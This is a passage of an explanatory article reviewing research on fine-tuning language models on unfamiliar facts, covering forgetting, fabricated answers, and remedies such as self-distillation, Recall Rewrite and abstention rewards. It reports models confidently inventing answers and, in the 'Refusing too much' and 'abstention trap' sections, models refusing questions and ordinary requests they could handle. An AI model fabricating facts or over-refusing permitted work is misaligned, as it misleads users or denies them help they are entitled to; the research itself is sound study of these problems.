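But the formula can't predict how much forgetting occurs. If the overlaps equaled the similarities in the table, a million codes would give an S of at least 200,000, while 10,000 city-like names would give at most 10,000. The codes should then do more damage, but they caused a loss of at most 4 points, while the names caused a loss of 10.3. The derivation also assumes that each new fact has a different answer, although the experiment reused the same countries, and that keys stay fixed during training,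 although the researchers measured them moving. The researchers present the account as qualitative and use it only to predict which conditions cause more forgetting.

Interference from new facts doesn't explain every error after fine-tuning either. The smallest model could initially answer about 15 to 17 percent of questions about facts it knew only weakly. Training only on highly familiar facts reduced this to 4 or 5 percent, while adding unfamiliar facts to the training data left it at about 14 percent. Kaplan and colleagues suggest that practice on well-known facts teaches the model a way of retrieving answers that works poorly for weakly known ones.

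### Learning the task without losing the facts

If storing new facts damages old ones, preventing the network from storing new facts should protect the old ones. Most language models are transformers, which alternate between attention layers, which move information between tokens, and feed-forward layers, which process each token separately and hold much of the factual knowledge. The researchers froze some of the parameters in these layers and trained the rest on equal numbers of familiar and unfamiliar questions.

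| Parameters trained | New facts learned | Old facts still answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Attention layers only | 1.0% | 93.1% |
| Output part of the feed-forward layers | 8.6% | 91.8% |
| Input part of the feed-forward layers | 24.2% | 88.3% |
| All of the feed-forward layers | 94.1% | 78.2% |
| Everything | 94.6% | 78.0% |
| Everything, with no unfamiliar questions in the data | – | 95.8% |

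The attention-only model was trained on the same unfamiliar answers as the others but stored almost none of them, and it forgot little, so exposure to such answers is not enough to cause forgetting. How well this kind of freezing prevents forgetting depends on the model. In the two larger models, training all the attention parameters still caused forgetting, and the researchers had to restrict training to one matrix in each attention layer.

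Freezing is no help to a developer who wants the model to learn the new facts. For that case the researchers used self-distillation. They trained the model for one pass on familiar questions, so that it learned the format, and saved a copy. They then trained it on all the questions while adding a penalty to the log loss:

total loss = log loss + λ × (divergence from the saved copy's predictions)

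The saved copy acts as a teacher, but it has no extra information, unlike teachers that are given a hidden solution. With λ = 1, the drop in accuracy on old questions shrank from about 15 points to 2, and the model still learned 93.4 percent of the new facts. Penalizing changes to the parameters was much less effective, leaving old-fact accuracy at 80 to 83 percent, compared with 91 percent for self-distillation.

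In the experiment with 10,000 city-like names, restricting the penalty to the saved copy's 76 most likely tokens at each position worked as well as applying it to the whole vocabulary. Restricting it to 76 random tokens had no benefit. The penalty seems to work by preserving the ranking among plausible answers, such as Italy ahead of Greece.

Both remedies also worked on 15,000 examples from Alpaca, an ordinary instruction dataset. Factual accuracy fell from its peak by 7.4 points with standard SFT, 1.7 with self-distillation and 0.9 with attention-only training. Graders preferred the self-distilled and standard models' answers to the reference answers about equally often, and the attention-only model's answers slightly less often. The factual test had only 229 questions, so the two remedies differed by about two questions.

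### Hidden facts and lost facts

A wrong answer doesn't prove that the network has lost the fact. In *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) trained a small network on two groups of invented people. The answers for group A came from one half of the possible cities, employers and so on, and those for group B came from the other half. The researchers then fine-tuned the network only on new people whose answers came from B's half. Recall of A's facts collapsed, partly recovered as training on the new people continued, and later declined slowly. Since A's facts never reappeared in training, the ones that came back must still have been stored when recall collapsed.

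The network first learns that the answers to the new facts all lie in B's half. Because questions about old and new people look alike, this shifts the scores for all of them toward B's half, and A's correct answers are outscored. Once the network has learned the new people individually, the shift is no longer needed and partly reverses. Subtracting the average change in the scores of A's answers removed the collapse and left only the slow decline.

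A similar shift occurred in OLMo 2 1B, a real pre-trained model. It was fine-tuned on invented people in one run and on real products with unfamiliar makers in another. Recall of old facts collapsed in both runs and recovered without help only in the run with invented people. In both runs, though, removing a single direction from the update to each weight matrix restored recall of most of the old facts. Removing a random direction of the same size had no effect.

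This complicates the choice between a habit and damage. The common shift is a general push toward the kind of answer in the new examples, which is close to what Schulman's argument describes. But it also makes the model fail questions whose answers it still stores. The shift might also explain why the PaLM model trained on the locations of places got worse at naming company founders. Similarity between names doesn't explain that result well.

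The slow decline looks more like the interference that Kaplan and colleagues describe. The answers for their new places were mostly real countries, like the answers for the old ones, and Palit and colleagues found steady forgetting without a collapse in this situation. Kaplan and colleagues also found that the representations of old subjects moved relative to one another, which a purely common shift would not have caused.

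In another experiment, Dang and colleagues trained a model on questions about unfamiliar people and put a small set of questions about familiar people at the end. When this set made up 20 percent of the data, accuracy on other familiar people came close to that of a model trained only on familiar ones. The same examples helped less when the researchers shuffled them into the rest of the data. Accuracy also improved on attributes missing from the final set, such as birth years when the set had no questions about them. The model can't have relearned those facts from the final examples, so it must still have stored many of them.

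Dang and colleagues attribute the errors to weaker attention to the names in questions. But *How do language models learn facts?* reports that a small network trained on invented biographies lost much of its recall within a few hundred steps of fine-tuning on new people, while its attention patterns stayed stable. The researchers found the same main pattern of results in a network with no attention layers, which points to the feed-forward layers. Weaker attention can't fully explain Dang and colleagues' own data either. Their penalty on changes in attention outputs improved accuracy on the Wikidata questions, even though attention to the names in those questions fell further.

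Unfamiliarity does seem to be what matters in the biography experiment. Fine-tuning on people who had appeared only rarely in the earlier training data raised accuracy on them from about 50 to nearly 70 percent, without the rapid collapse. Mixing old biographies into the training data for new people helped recall recover but didn't prevent the initial drop.

### Questions the model never could answer

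Kaplan and colleagues measure only whether a model forgets facts it knew. A model that still placed Milan in Italy but began inventing a country for every unfamiliar town would therefore get a perfect score. Schulman's argument is about this kind of invention, and *What Models Know, How Well They Know It* (2026) likewise argues that a model trained on unfamiliar facts tends to answer unanswerable questions.

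The evidence on such questions favors a learned habit. In an experiment by Kang, Wallace and colleagues, replacing unfamiliar answers with "I don't know" reduced false answers, but replacing answers at random did not. Becker and colleagues also found that models trained on a larger share of unfamiliar claims refused unanswerable questions less reliably. Interference between similar facts doesn't predict either result, but it does explain why accuracy fell as the model learned the unknown examples in the regression from the PaLM experiment, and why similar names make forgetting worse.

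Pre-training contributes to fabrication too. In *How do language models learn facts?*, the network at first gave each possible answer about people outside its training data roughly the right overall probability. It became overconfident about these people as soon as it began to learn facts about individuals. Suppose there are 50 equally common universities. A model that knows nothing about a person does best by giving each university a probability of 2 percent, for a loss of 3.91. If it instead puts 90 percent on one university at random and spreads the rest evenly, its expected loss is 6.07. Training on a fixed set of people doesn't penalize this overconfidence, because people outside that set never appear in training.

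This overconfidence may also contribute to forgetting. When fine-tuning introduces the strangers, training first has to undo the network's confident wrong guesses, and the network loses old facts during those steps. The network was still less confident about strangers than about people it had already been trained on, so its confidence partly distinguished the two groups.

*Feeling of Knowing in Large Language Models* (Fu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to a joint measurement. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 5,000 trivia questions and tested it on 1,000 others. They also asked it whether it could answer each question, and measured how often a question it got right received a higher "yes" score than one it got wrong, where 0.5 is chance. Accuracy on the test questions fell from 67.2 to 54.6 percent, and the second measure fell from 0.688 to 0.519. After training, the model classified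 almost every question as answerable.

A model can become a worse judge of its own knowledge without losing accuracy overall. Fu and colleagues also tried a gentler method, in which the model wrote its own answers and trained only on the corrected part. Test accuracy rose slightly, to 67.9 percent, but the measure of self-knowledge still fell to 0.603. In another experiment, ordinary fine-tuning raised test accuracy in all seven models but lowered self-knowledge in six.

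However, a model that gets worse at judging whether it can answer a question doesn't necessarily fabricate more often. After the gentler training, the model less often claimed wrongly that it could answer, and more often claimed wrongly that it couldn't. The study also doesn't isolate unfamiliar answers as the cause, because the original model could already answer about two thirds of the training questions and the study had no comparison model trained only on those.

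### Measuring both effects in one model

An experiment that measures both forgetting and fabrication needs a model that can decline to answer. Otherwise the model will fabricate answers to almost every unfamiliar question from the start, and further training can't raise the rate much. Researchers could first use further pre-training to teach a base model which country each of several thousand invented places is in, so that they know exactly which facts it has seen. They would then use SFT to teach it to answer questions about those places and to say "I don't know" about others.

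Three copies of this model would train for the same number of further steps on questions with true answers and no abstentions. One would train on familiar places, one on unfamiliar places with city-like names, and one on unfamiliar places with codes for names. The test would include familiar places left out of this training and places no copy had seen, some with city-like names and some with codes. Testing both kinds of name would show whether any guessing habit applies only to codes.

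A wrong country for a familiar place that the model previously got right would count as forgetting, and a wrong country for a never-seen place would count as fabrication. An answer of "I don't know" for a place the model used to get right would be a separate error, since the model may still store the fact. The copy trained on familiar places is necessary because any training without abstentions may weaken the tendency to abstain. If the fabrication rate rose from 10 to 30 percent in that copy and from 10 to 70 percent in a copy trained on unfamiliar places, the unfamiliar answers would account for 40 points of the second copy's 60-point increase.

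| Explanation | Forgetting, compared with the familiar-places copy | Fabrication, compared with the familiar-places copy |
|---|---|---|
| Habit of answering | Little change | More, with city-like names and with codes |
| Limited capacity | More with both kinds of name, once there are enough new facts | No clear prediction |
| Interference between similar facts | More with city-like names, little with codes | No clear prediction |

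More than one explanation could be right. If the copy trained on codes fabricated more but forgot almost nothing, unfamiliar answers would have taught it to guess without damaging its stored facts. To find out whether the copies still stored the facts they seemed to have forgotten, the researchers could then train each copy briefly on a few other familiar places and repeat the test.

They should also test the copies repeatedly during training. A habit of answering could form in the first pass or two, before the model has stored many of the new facts, while interference should grow as it stores them. If fabrication rose before interference did, stopping early would protect the facts the model had stored before fine-tuning but still leave it more likely to fabricate answers about others.

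## Can demonstrations be matched to what the model knows?

Freezing parameters and self-distillation can protect facts a model already has, but neither changes the demonstrations. If unfamiliar answers also teach a model to guess, a developer could instead change the answers to require only what the base model knows. The developer would have to find out what the model knows and decide what should replace the rest.

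### From relabeling to rewriting

In *R-Tuning*, Zhang, Diao and colleagues (2023) had a model answer every training question once and put the questions it got wrong into an uncertain set. One version of the method replaces the correct answers to these questions with an admission of uncertainty. The main version keeps every correct answer and adds "I am sure" after it if the model got the question right, or "I am unsure" if it didn't, so the model still trains on unfamiliar answers but also learns to mark them as uncertain. For data without correct answers, the researchers asked the model each question ten times and treated the half of the questions with the most varied answers as uncertain.

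On exam questions in subjects covered by the training data, R-Tuning improved how well a 13-billion-parameter LLaMA model's confidence ranked its right answers above its wrong ones. The model scored 68.9 out of 100, compared with 51.9 after ordinary fine-tuning. The 7-billion-parameter model gained less than a point, and on one set of questions from other subjects its score fell from 78.1 to 74.6.

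A single label suits a one-word answer better than a biography, which may mix dozens of familiar and unfamiliar claims. *FLAME* (Lin, Gao and colleagues, 2024) avoids labels by having the base model write the training answers. The idea came from a pilot study with Llama 2 7B. When the model could consult retrieved documents, 55.4 percent of the claims in its biographies were correct, compared with 39.1 percent when it wrote from memory. A copy fine-tuned on the more accurate biographies then got 35.7 percent of its claims right, slightly below the 37.9 percent for a copy fine-tuned on the others. DPO lowered accuracy much further, to 23.5 percent, when the preferred biographies were written with documents and the rejected ones without them.

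In the full method, a model first classifies each instruction by whether it calls for facts. A request for a story about a pig on the moon doesn't, so it keeps its human answer. For a factual instruction, the base model is given five similar instructions with human answers and then writes ten answers, which become the training targets. Lin and colleagues tested this on Llama 2 70B with 3,200 instructions. After training on human answers alone, 44.7 percent of the claims in the model's biographies were correct, compared with 49.5 percent after training with FLAME. The average number of false claims per biography fell from 26.8 to 19.5, and the average number of true ones fell from 21.1 to 19.9.

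The base model's own answers can be false, though, and can omit things the model knows. A method called UNITcut instead starts with the human answer, splits it into claims, and deletes those to which the base model assigns a low probability. This takes little computation, but as Becker and colleagues point out, the probability also depends on how a claim is worded and where it appears in the text.

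Their own method, Recall Rewrite, asks the base model about each claim instead:

1. A stronger model, GPT-5-mini, splits the human answer into claims and sets aside those that need no stored knowledge, such as opinions.
2. It writes five different questions about each remaining claim.
3. The base model answers each question twice.
4. GPT-5-mini judges whether each answer agrees with the claim, contradicts it or does neither.
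5. A claim counts as known if at least two of the questions get an agreeing answer and at most two get a contradicting one.
6. GPT-5-mini rewrites the human answer without the unknown claims, or replaces it with a refusal if too little is left.

One human answer in the data puts dark matter at about 85 percent of the matter in the universe. The base model of Qwen 3 4B gave 27 percent all ten times, which is dark matter's share of all mass and energy, so the rewrite dropped the figure and kept the rest of the answer. In another case, the base model attributed a line from the Beatles' "Dear Prudence" to U2 all ten times, so the rewrite replaced the whole answer with a refusal. Both deleted claims were true. The method checks whether the model can recall a claim, not whether the claim is correct, so it would keep a misconception that the human writer and the model share.

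### Five versions of one dataset

Becker and colleagues compared these rewriting methods by fine-tuning the Qwen 3 4B base model on different versions of the same data, with the same training settings. They used 3,468 English opening exchanges from the volunteer-written OpenAssistant collection. The base model couldn't reliably recall 21 percent of the claims that required knowledge. The researchers also added a variant of FLAME called Evidence Rewrite, which checks the model's own answers against Wikipedia and removes unsupported claims.

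They then asked each fine-tuned model for biographies of 500 people and descriptions of 500 other subjects, from a benchmark called WildHalu. Another model checked every claim against Wikipedia or search results. The first three columns of figures are for the biographies.

| Training answers | Refusals | Supported claims | Share of claims supported | Share supported, WildHalu |
|---|---|---|---|---|
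| Human answers (standard SFT) | 4 | 5,061 | 36.0% | 76.6% |
| FLAME | 6 | 5,066 | 34.0% | 73.0% |
| Evidence Rewrite | 6 | 3,663 | 42.3% | 80.1% |
| UNITcut | 3 | 5,043 | 45.1% | 81.2% |
| Recall Rewrite | 252 | 2,561 | 56.2% | 84.2% |

Recall Rewrite produced the most reliable biographies, but the model refused to write about half of the people. These figures imply that unsupported claims fell from about 9,000 to about 2,000 and supported claims fell by half. UNITcut removed nearly 2,900 unsupported claims and almost no supported ones, so a developer who wants an informative model might prefer it.

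On the 248 people both models wrote about, the standard model averaged 14.7 true and 15.6 false claims, so 49 percent were true. Recall Rewrite averaged 10.3 true and 8.0 false, or 56 percent. So roughly 12 of the 20 points between the two methods come from refusing to write about harder subjects, and about 8 come from writing shorter, more accurate biographies of the rest.

Most of the refusals were sensible. For 224 of the 252 people, fewer than 40 percent of the standard model's claims were true. The standard model described the Danish archer Maja Jager, for example, as a Swedish singer who had won a television contest. It was mostly right about only one of the people Recall Rewrite refused to describe, Brazil's president Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva.

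The rewritten training data contained 302 refusals. When the researchers kept only 100 of them, the model refused to write 66 biographies and 43.9 percent of its claims were supported, slightly less than with UNITcut. Recall Rewrite's large lead therefore depends on the number of refusals in the training data as well as on deleting unfamiliar claims.

FLAME did no better than standard SFT here, although it had helped Llama 2 70B. Model size may explain the difference, because a model with 4 billion parameters probably makes more false claims in its own answers than one with 70 billion, which would make those answers worse training targets. But the two studies also used different base models and checking methods.

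### Leaving half of the unfamiliar claims in

Comparing finished methods can't show that familiarity itself matters, because each method also changes the length and style of the answers. So Becker and colleagues built three more training sets from the Recall Rewrite data. Each had the same prompts, with 1,777 answers and 302 refusals. The sets differed in whether all, half or none of the knowledge-dependent claims in the answers were known to the base model.

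| Known claims in training | Biographies refused | Supported claims | Share of claims supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 214 | 2,679 | 51.8% |
| 50% | 13 | 4,268 | 39.5% |
| 0% | 4 | 3,680 | 39.1% |

Almost all of the gain came from raising the proportion of known claims from 50 to 100 percent. Going from none to half raised the supported share by 0.4 points, and going from half to all raised it by another 12.3. On WildHalu, the supported share was 79.0 percent with no known claims, 78.7 percent with half and 84.7 percent with all.

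The refusals show a similar jump, even though every model trained on the same number of them. The log loss may explain why. In the fully known set, the answers never contain facts the model doesn't know, so failing to recall the facts a prompt calls for is a good sign that a refusal comes next. In the other two sets, demonstrators also answer with facts the model lacks, so failing to recall them is a much weaker sign. This supports Schulman's argument that unfamiliar answers teach a model to answer regardless of what it knows.

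The study has no result for data with between 50 and 100 percent known claims, where most real datasets would probably fall. The researchers counted 79 percent of the knowledge-dependent claims in the original data as already known. UNITcut's results suggest that an imperfect filter can still help, but it is unclear how clean the data have to be. The study also covers only one base model and one dataset. The answers with only unknown claims were shorter, at 12.6 claims each compared with 16.5.

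### Rewarding the right refusals

Reinforcement learning offers a different remedy. The developer doesn't have to work out in advance what the model knows, because training scores the answers the model gives. Kalai and colleagues' rule for when to answer extends to any scores. If a right answer earns r, a wrong one costs c and abstaining scores 0, a model with a probability p of being right gains by answering when

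p > c / (r + c)

Suppose a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong one carries a penalty c of 3 points, so that answering raises the expected score only when the model is more than 75 percent confident. A user asks 100 questions. The model has a 95 percent chance of being right on 50 of them, 60 percent on 30 and 10 percent on the other 20. If it answers everything, it gets 67.5 right and 32.5 wrong on average, for a score of −30. If it answers only the first 50, it gets 47.5 right and 2.5 wrong on average, for a score of 40. A model that maximizes this score therefore gives up 20 right answers to avoid 30 wrong ones. A developer who thinks that is too cautious can lower c.

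If abstaining earns a reward of *a* instead of 0, the threshold becomes (*a* + *c*) / (*r* + *c*). *Rewarding Intellectual Humility* (Jha, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) varied this reward for two small models on four-option medical exam questions. A right answer scored 1 and a wrong one scored −1.

| Reward for abstaining | Confidence needed to answer | Granite 3.3 2B abstained | Qwen 3 4B abstained |
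|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 0% | 0% |
| −0.25 | 37.5% | 7% | 6.5% |
| 0 | 50% | 78% | 16% |
| 0.3 | 65% | 100% | 41% |

In the first row, a blind guess among four options is as good as abstaining, and neither model abstained. As the threshold rose, both abstained more, as the formula predicts. But Granite abstained on every question at a threshold of 65 percent, which the formula doesn't predict, since a model that knows some medicine should be more than 65 percent sure of some answers. The percentages are also imprecise because there were only about 100 test questions.

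The example with 100 questions suggests how such a collapse can happen. A model that can't yet tell its strong questions from its weak ones scores −30 by answering everything and 0 by refusing everything. Training can push it toward refusing, and once it never answers, it gives no right answers for the reward to reinforce. In *KARL*, Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026) call this the abstention trap. They trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on questions people had typed into a search engine, with rewards of 1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer. In one setting the model soon abstained on every question.

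The alternative reward depends on whether the model seems able to answer. For each question, the model generates a group of responses. If at least one is right, right answers get a reward of 1, while wrong answers and abstentions get −1. If none is right, abstentions get 1 and wrong answers get −1. In the first of two training stages, half of the questions use a simpler reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else, so the model has no incentive on those questions to abstain before it has learned which questions it can answer. The second stage uses the new reward for every question.

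| Training of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Right | Abstained | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.7% | 6.0% | 55.3% |
| SFT on correct answers | 40.0% | 0.0% | 60.0% |
| R-Tuning with "I don't know" | 24.8% | 56.8% | 18.4% |
| RL, 1 for right and 0 otherwise | 56.3% | 0.0% | 43.7% |
| RL, 1 / 0 / −1 | 34.9% | 53.6% | 11.5% |
| KARL | 42.7% | 40.6% | 16.7% |

SFT on correct answers removed the few abstentions the model had started with. KARL cut wrong answers by more than two thirds, and the model still gave slightly more right answers than before training. R-Tuning left about as many wrong answers as KARL but far fewer right ones.

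KARL's reward allows more guessing than the fixed one. Suppose seven of the eight responses in a group attempt an answer. Abstaining in the eighth earns 1 only if all seven are wrong, which has probability (1 − p)⁷, where p is the chance that an attempt is right. Answering earns 1 with probability p, so it has the higher expected reward when p is above about 20 percent. With fixed rewards of 1, 0 and −1, the threshold is 50 percent. This rough calculation ignores how the training algorithm rescales rewards within a group, but it fits the table, where KARL produces more wrong answers than the fixed reward and many more right ones.

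KARL needs answers that a grader can mark right or wrong, so it is poorly suited to biographies and other long texts. For those, developers need a reward that checks individual claims, such as the reward model Kang and colleagues used, which was trained on the model's own answers.

Schulman and Goldberg wanted SFT to teach some abstention before RL, and results from the Granite model on open-ended math problems support them. Granite almost never abstained before training, and RL alone didn't change that. Jha and colleagues then tried adding SFT before RL, with a random 30 percent of the answers replaced by "I don't know". After RL, the model abstained on 39 percent of the problems, and its wrong answers fell from 54 to 26 percent. Using R-Tuning to choose which answers to replace led to fewer right answers and more wrong ones than choosing at random. Jha and colleagues attribute this to too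 much abstention after SFT, when about 60 percent of the model's answers were "I don't know", which RL couldn't undo.

### Demonstrations or later training?

Becker and colleagues also looked at how later training changes a model that learned from ordinary demonstrations, using the checkpoints the Allen Institute released for each training stage of Olmo 3 7B Instruct. After SFT, 30.7 percent of the claims in the model's biographies were supported, and it refused 9 of the 500 requests. After preference training with DPO, 45.7 percent were supported and it refused 200 requests. After RL, the figures were 51.8 percent and 229. Most of the change came with DPO.

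Starting from the same base model, Recall Rewrite with SFT alone had 47.3 percent of its claims supported on biographies, compared with 37.3 percent for SFT on the original OpenAssistant answers. The finished Olmo model had a higher percentage than Recall Rewrite on biographies and also gave more supported claims, 4,860 against 3,730. On WildHalu, Recall Rewrite did better, with 82.7 percent supported against 78.5. The two models trained on different data, so this isn't a clean comparison of the remedies. Nobody has yet tested whether matched demonstrations still help a model that also goes through the later training stages.

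### Refusing too much

Models trained to abstain often do so even on subjects they know. An and Xu (2025), in *Teaching LLMs to Abstain via Fine-Grained Semantic Confidence Reward*, applied R-Tuning to Llama 3 8B with simple questions about relations between things. The share of questions it answered correctly fell from 48.8 to 40.5 percent on questions of that kind, from 68.4 to 26.3 percent on general trivia, and from 65.3 to 14.6 percent on science exam questions. An and Xu's own RL method rewards a model for saying "sure" only when most of its sampled answers agree. With the same training questions, it kept trivia accuracy at 61.7 percent.

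Part of the problem is that questions can be mislabeled as known or unknown. An, Lou and colleagues (2026) note in *Purging the Gray Zone* that a lucky guess makes an unknown answer look known, and that bad formatting can make a known answer look unknown. They trained a simple classifier on the model's internal state to predict whether the model would answer correctly, then fine-tuned only on the quarter of the questions where the classifier was most certain. Dropping the doubtful examples helped modestly. For Llama 3 8B, the combined score for answering known questions and declining unknown ones rose from 74.4 with R-Tuning to as much as 77.1 on trivia, and from 63.5 to 69.3 on science questions.

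Recall Rewrite also makes such mistakes. One OpenAssistant answer says that Warsaw became Poland-Lithuania's capital in 1596. The base model recalled the year in nine of ten answers, but the method deleted the claim because the questions also asked for the city, which the model got wrong three times. The method replaced 302 answers with refusals, including 7 from which it had deleted nothing. One of the 7 answered a logic puzzle about whether someone who has eaten no food today can have eaten pizza. Another 107 had lost at most a quarter of their knowledge-dependent claims, and many of these were programs.

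The fine-tuned model learned the same caution. It refused to describe Lovenox, an anti-clotting drug, although all 21 of the standard model's claims about it were correct. It also refused 30 of 541 prompts in an instruction-following test, mostly requests for creative writing. Its average score on four general benchmarks was still close to the standard model's, at 68.9 compared with 69.8.

The extra caution helped on questions with no valid answer. In a test about invented concepts, the model declined 66.3 percent of the unanswerable questions, up from 43.9 percent with standard SFT. But a larger share of its refusals were mistaken, 28.6 percent compared with 21.0 percent.

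### One dataset for each model

Everyone who downloads OpenAssistant gets the same answers, but a version matched to what a model knows fits only the model that was tested. Of the same 39,853 knowledge-dependent claims, Recall Rewrite deleted 8,199 for Qwen 3 4B and 7,685 for Olmo 3 7B. A developer who trains a new base model on more text would have to test the claims again, or the new model would learn to withhold facts that it knows but the old one didn't. Labels can also go out of date during fine-tuning, as the model's ability to answer changes. Gao and colleagues avoid this by judging each question from the model's current answers.

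Recall Rewrite cost $43.98 in fees for GPT-5-mini, or about 1.3 cents per example. At that rate, the 2.27 million examples for the smaller Olmo 3 Think model would cost about $29,000. The actual cost would probably be much higher, because reasoning examples are far longer than OpenAssistant's answers. The base model also has to give ten answers per claim, two to each of five questions, which came to nearly 400,000 answers for this small dataset. The claims and questions don't depend on the base model, so a developer could reuse them for the next one and pay GPT-5-mini fees only for judging the new answers and rewriting the examples, which came to $14.36 here.

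For a large company, these sums are small compared with the cost of training. Judging long, complicated answers may be the harder problem. Becker and colleagues recommend Recall Rewrite more as a precise diagnostic tool than as a recipe for all SFT data, and they haven't tested it on reasoning, tool use or long conversations.

### How often current models guess

The leading models still differ greatly in how often they guess. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* tests factual knowledge in fields such as law, health and software. Its "hallucination rate" is the share of questions a model answered wrongly instead of declining, out of all those it didn't get right.

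In November 2026, Artificial Analysis put this rate at 59 percent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum reasoning effort, in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...*. Its late-October article *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1...* gave 50 percent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at maximum effort, 11 percent for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at high effort and 4 percent for Gemini 4 Argon. The benchmark's page lists 4 percent for Gemini 4 Carbon at medium effort, so the effort setting may also affect the rate. But Artificial Analysis replaced its question set in October, and the two Carbon figures may come from different versions of the benchmark.

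Models that know more don't necessarily guess less. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest accuracy on the benchmark, at 79 percent. Its net score, the share of right answers minus the share of wrong ones, is 67, so it answers about 12 percent of the questions wrongly. That is more than half of the questions it doesn't get right. The small model LFM3-1.7B, by contrast, has one of the lowest guessing rates, at 8 percent.

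A company can also change the rate quickly. The Decoder's *Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tops Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index* reports a drop of 38 percentage points from Gemini 3 Pro to Gemini 3.1 Pro. But outsiders can't trace the rates to SFT, because the companies haven't published how they trained the models. A high rate could come from unfamiliar demonstrations, rewards that encourage guessing, or pre-training, and a low one from matched demonstrations or a penalty for wrong answers. The training stage can matter a lot. Olmo 3's refusals rose from 9 to 200 between two checkpoints, which outsiders could compare only because the Allen Institute had released both.
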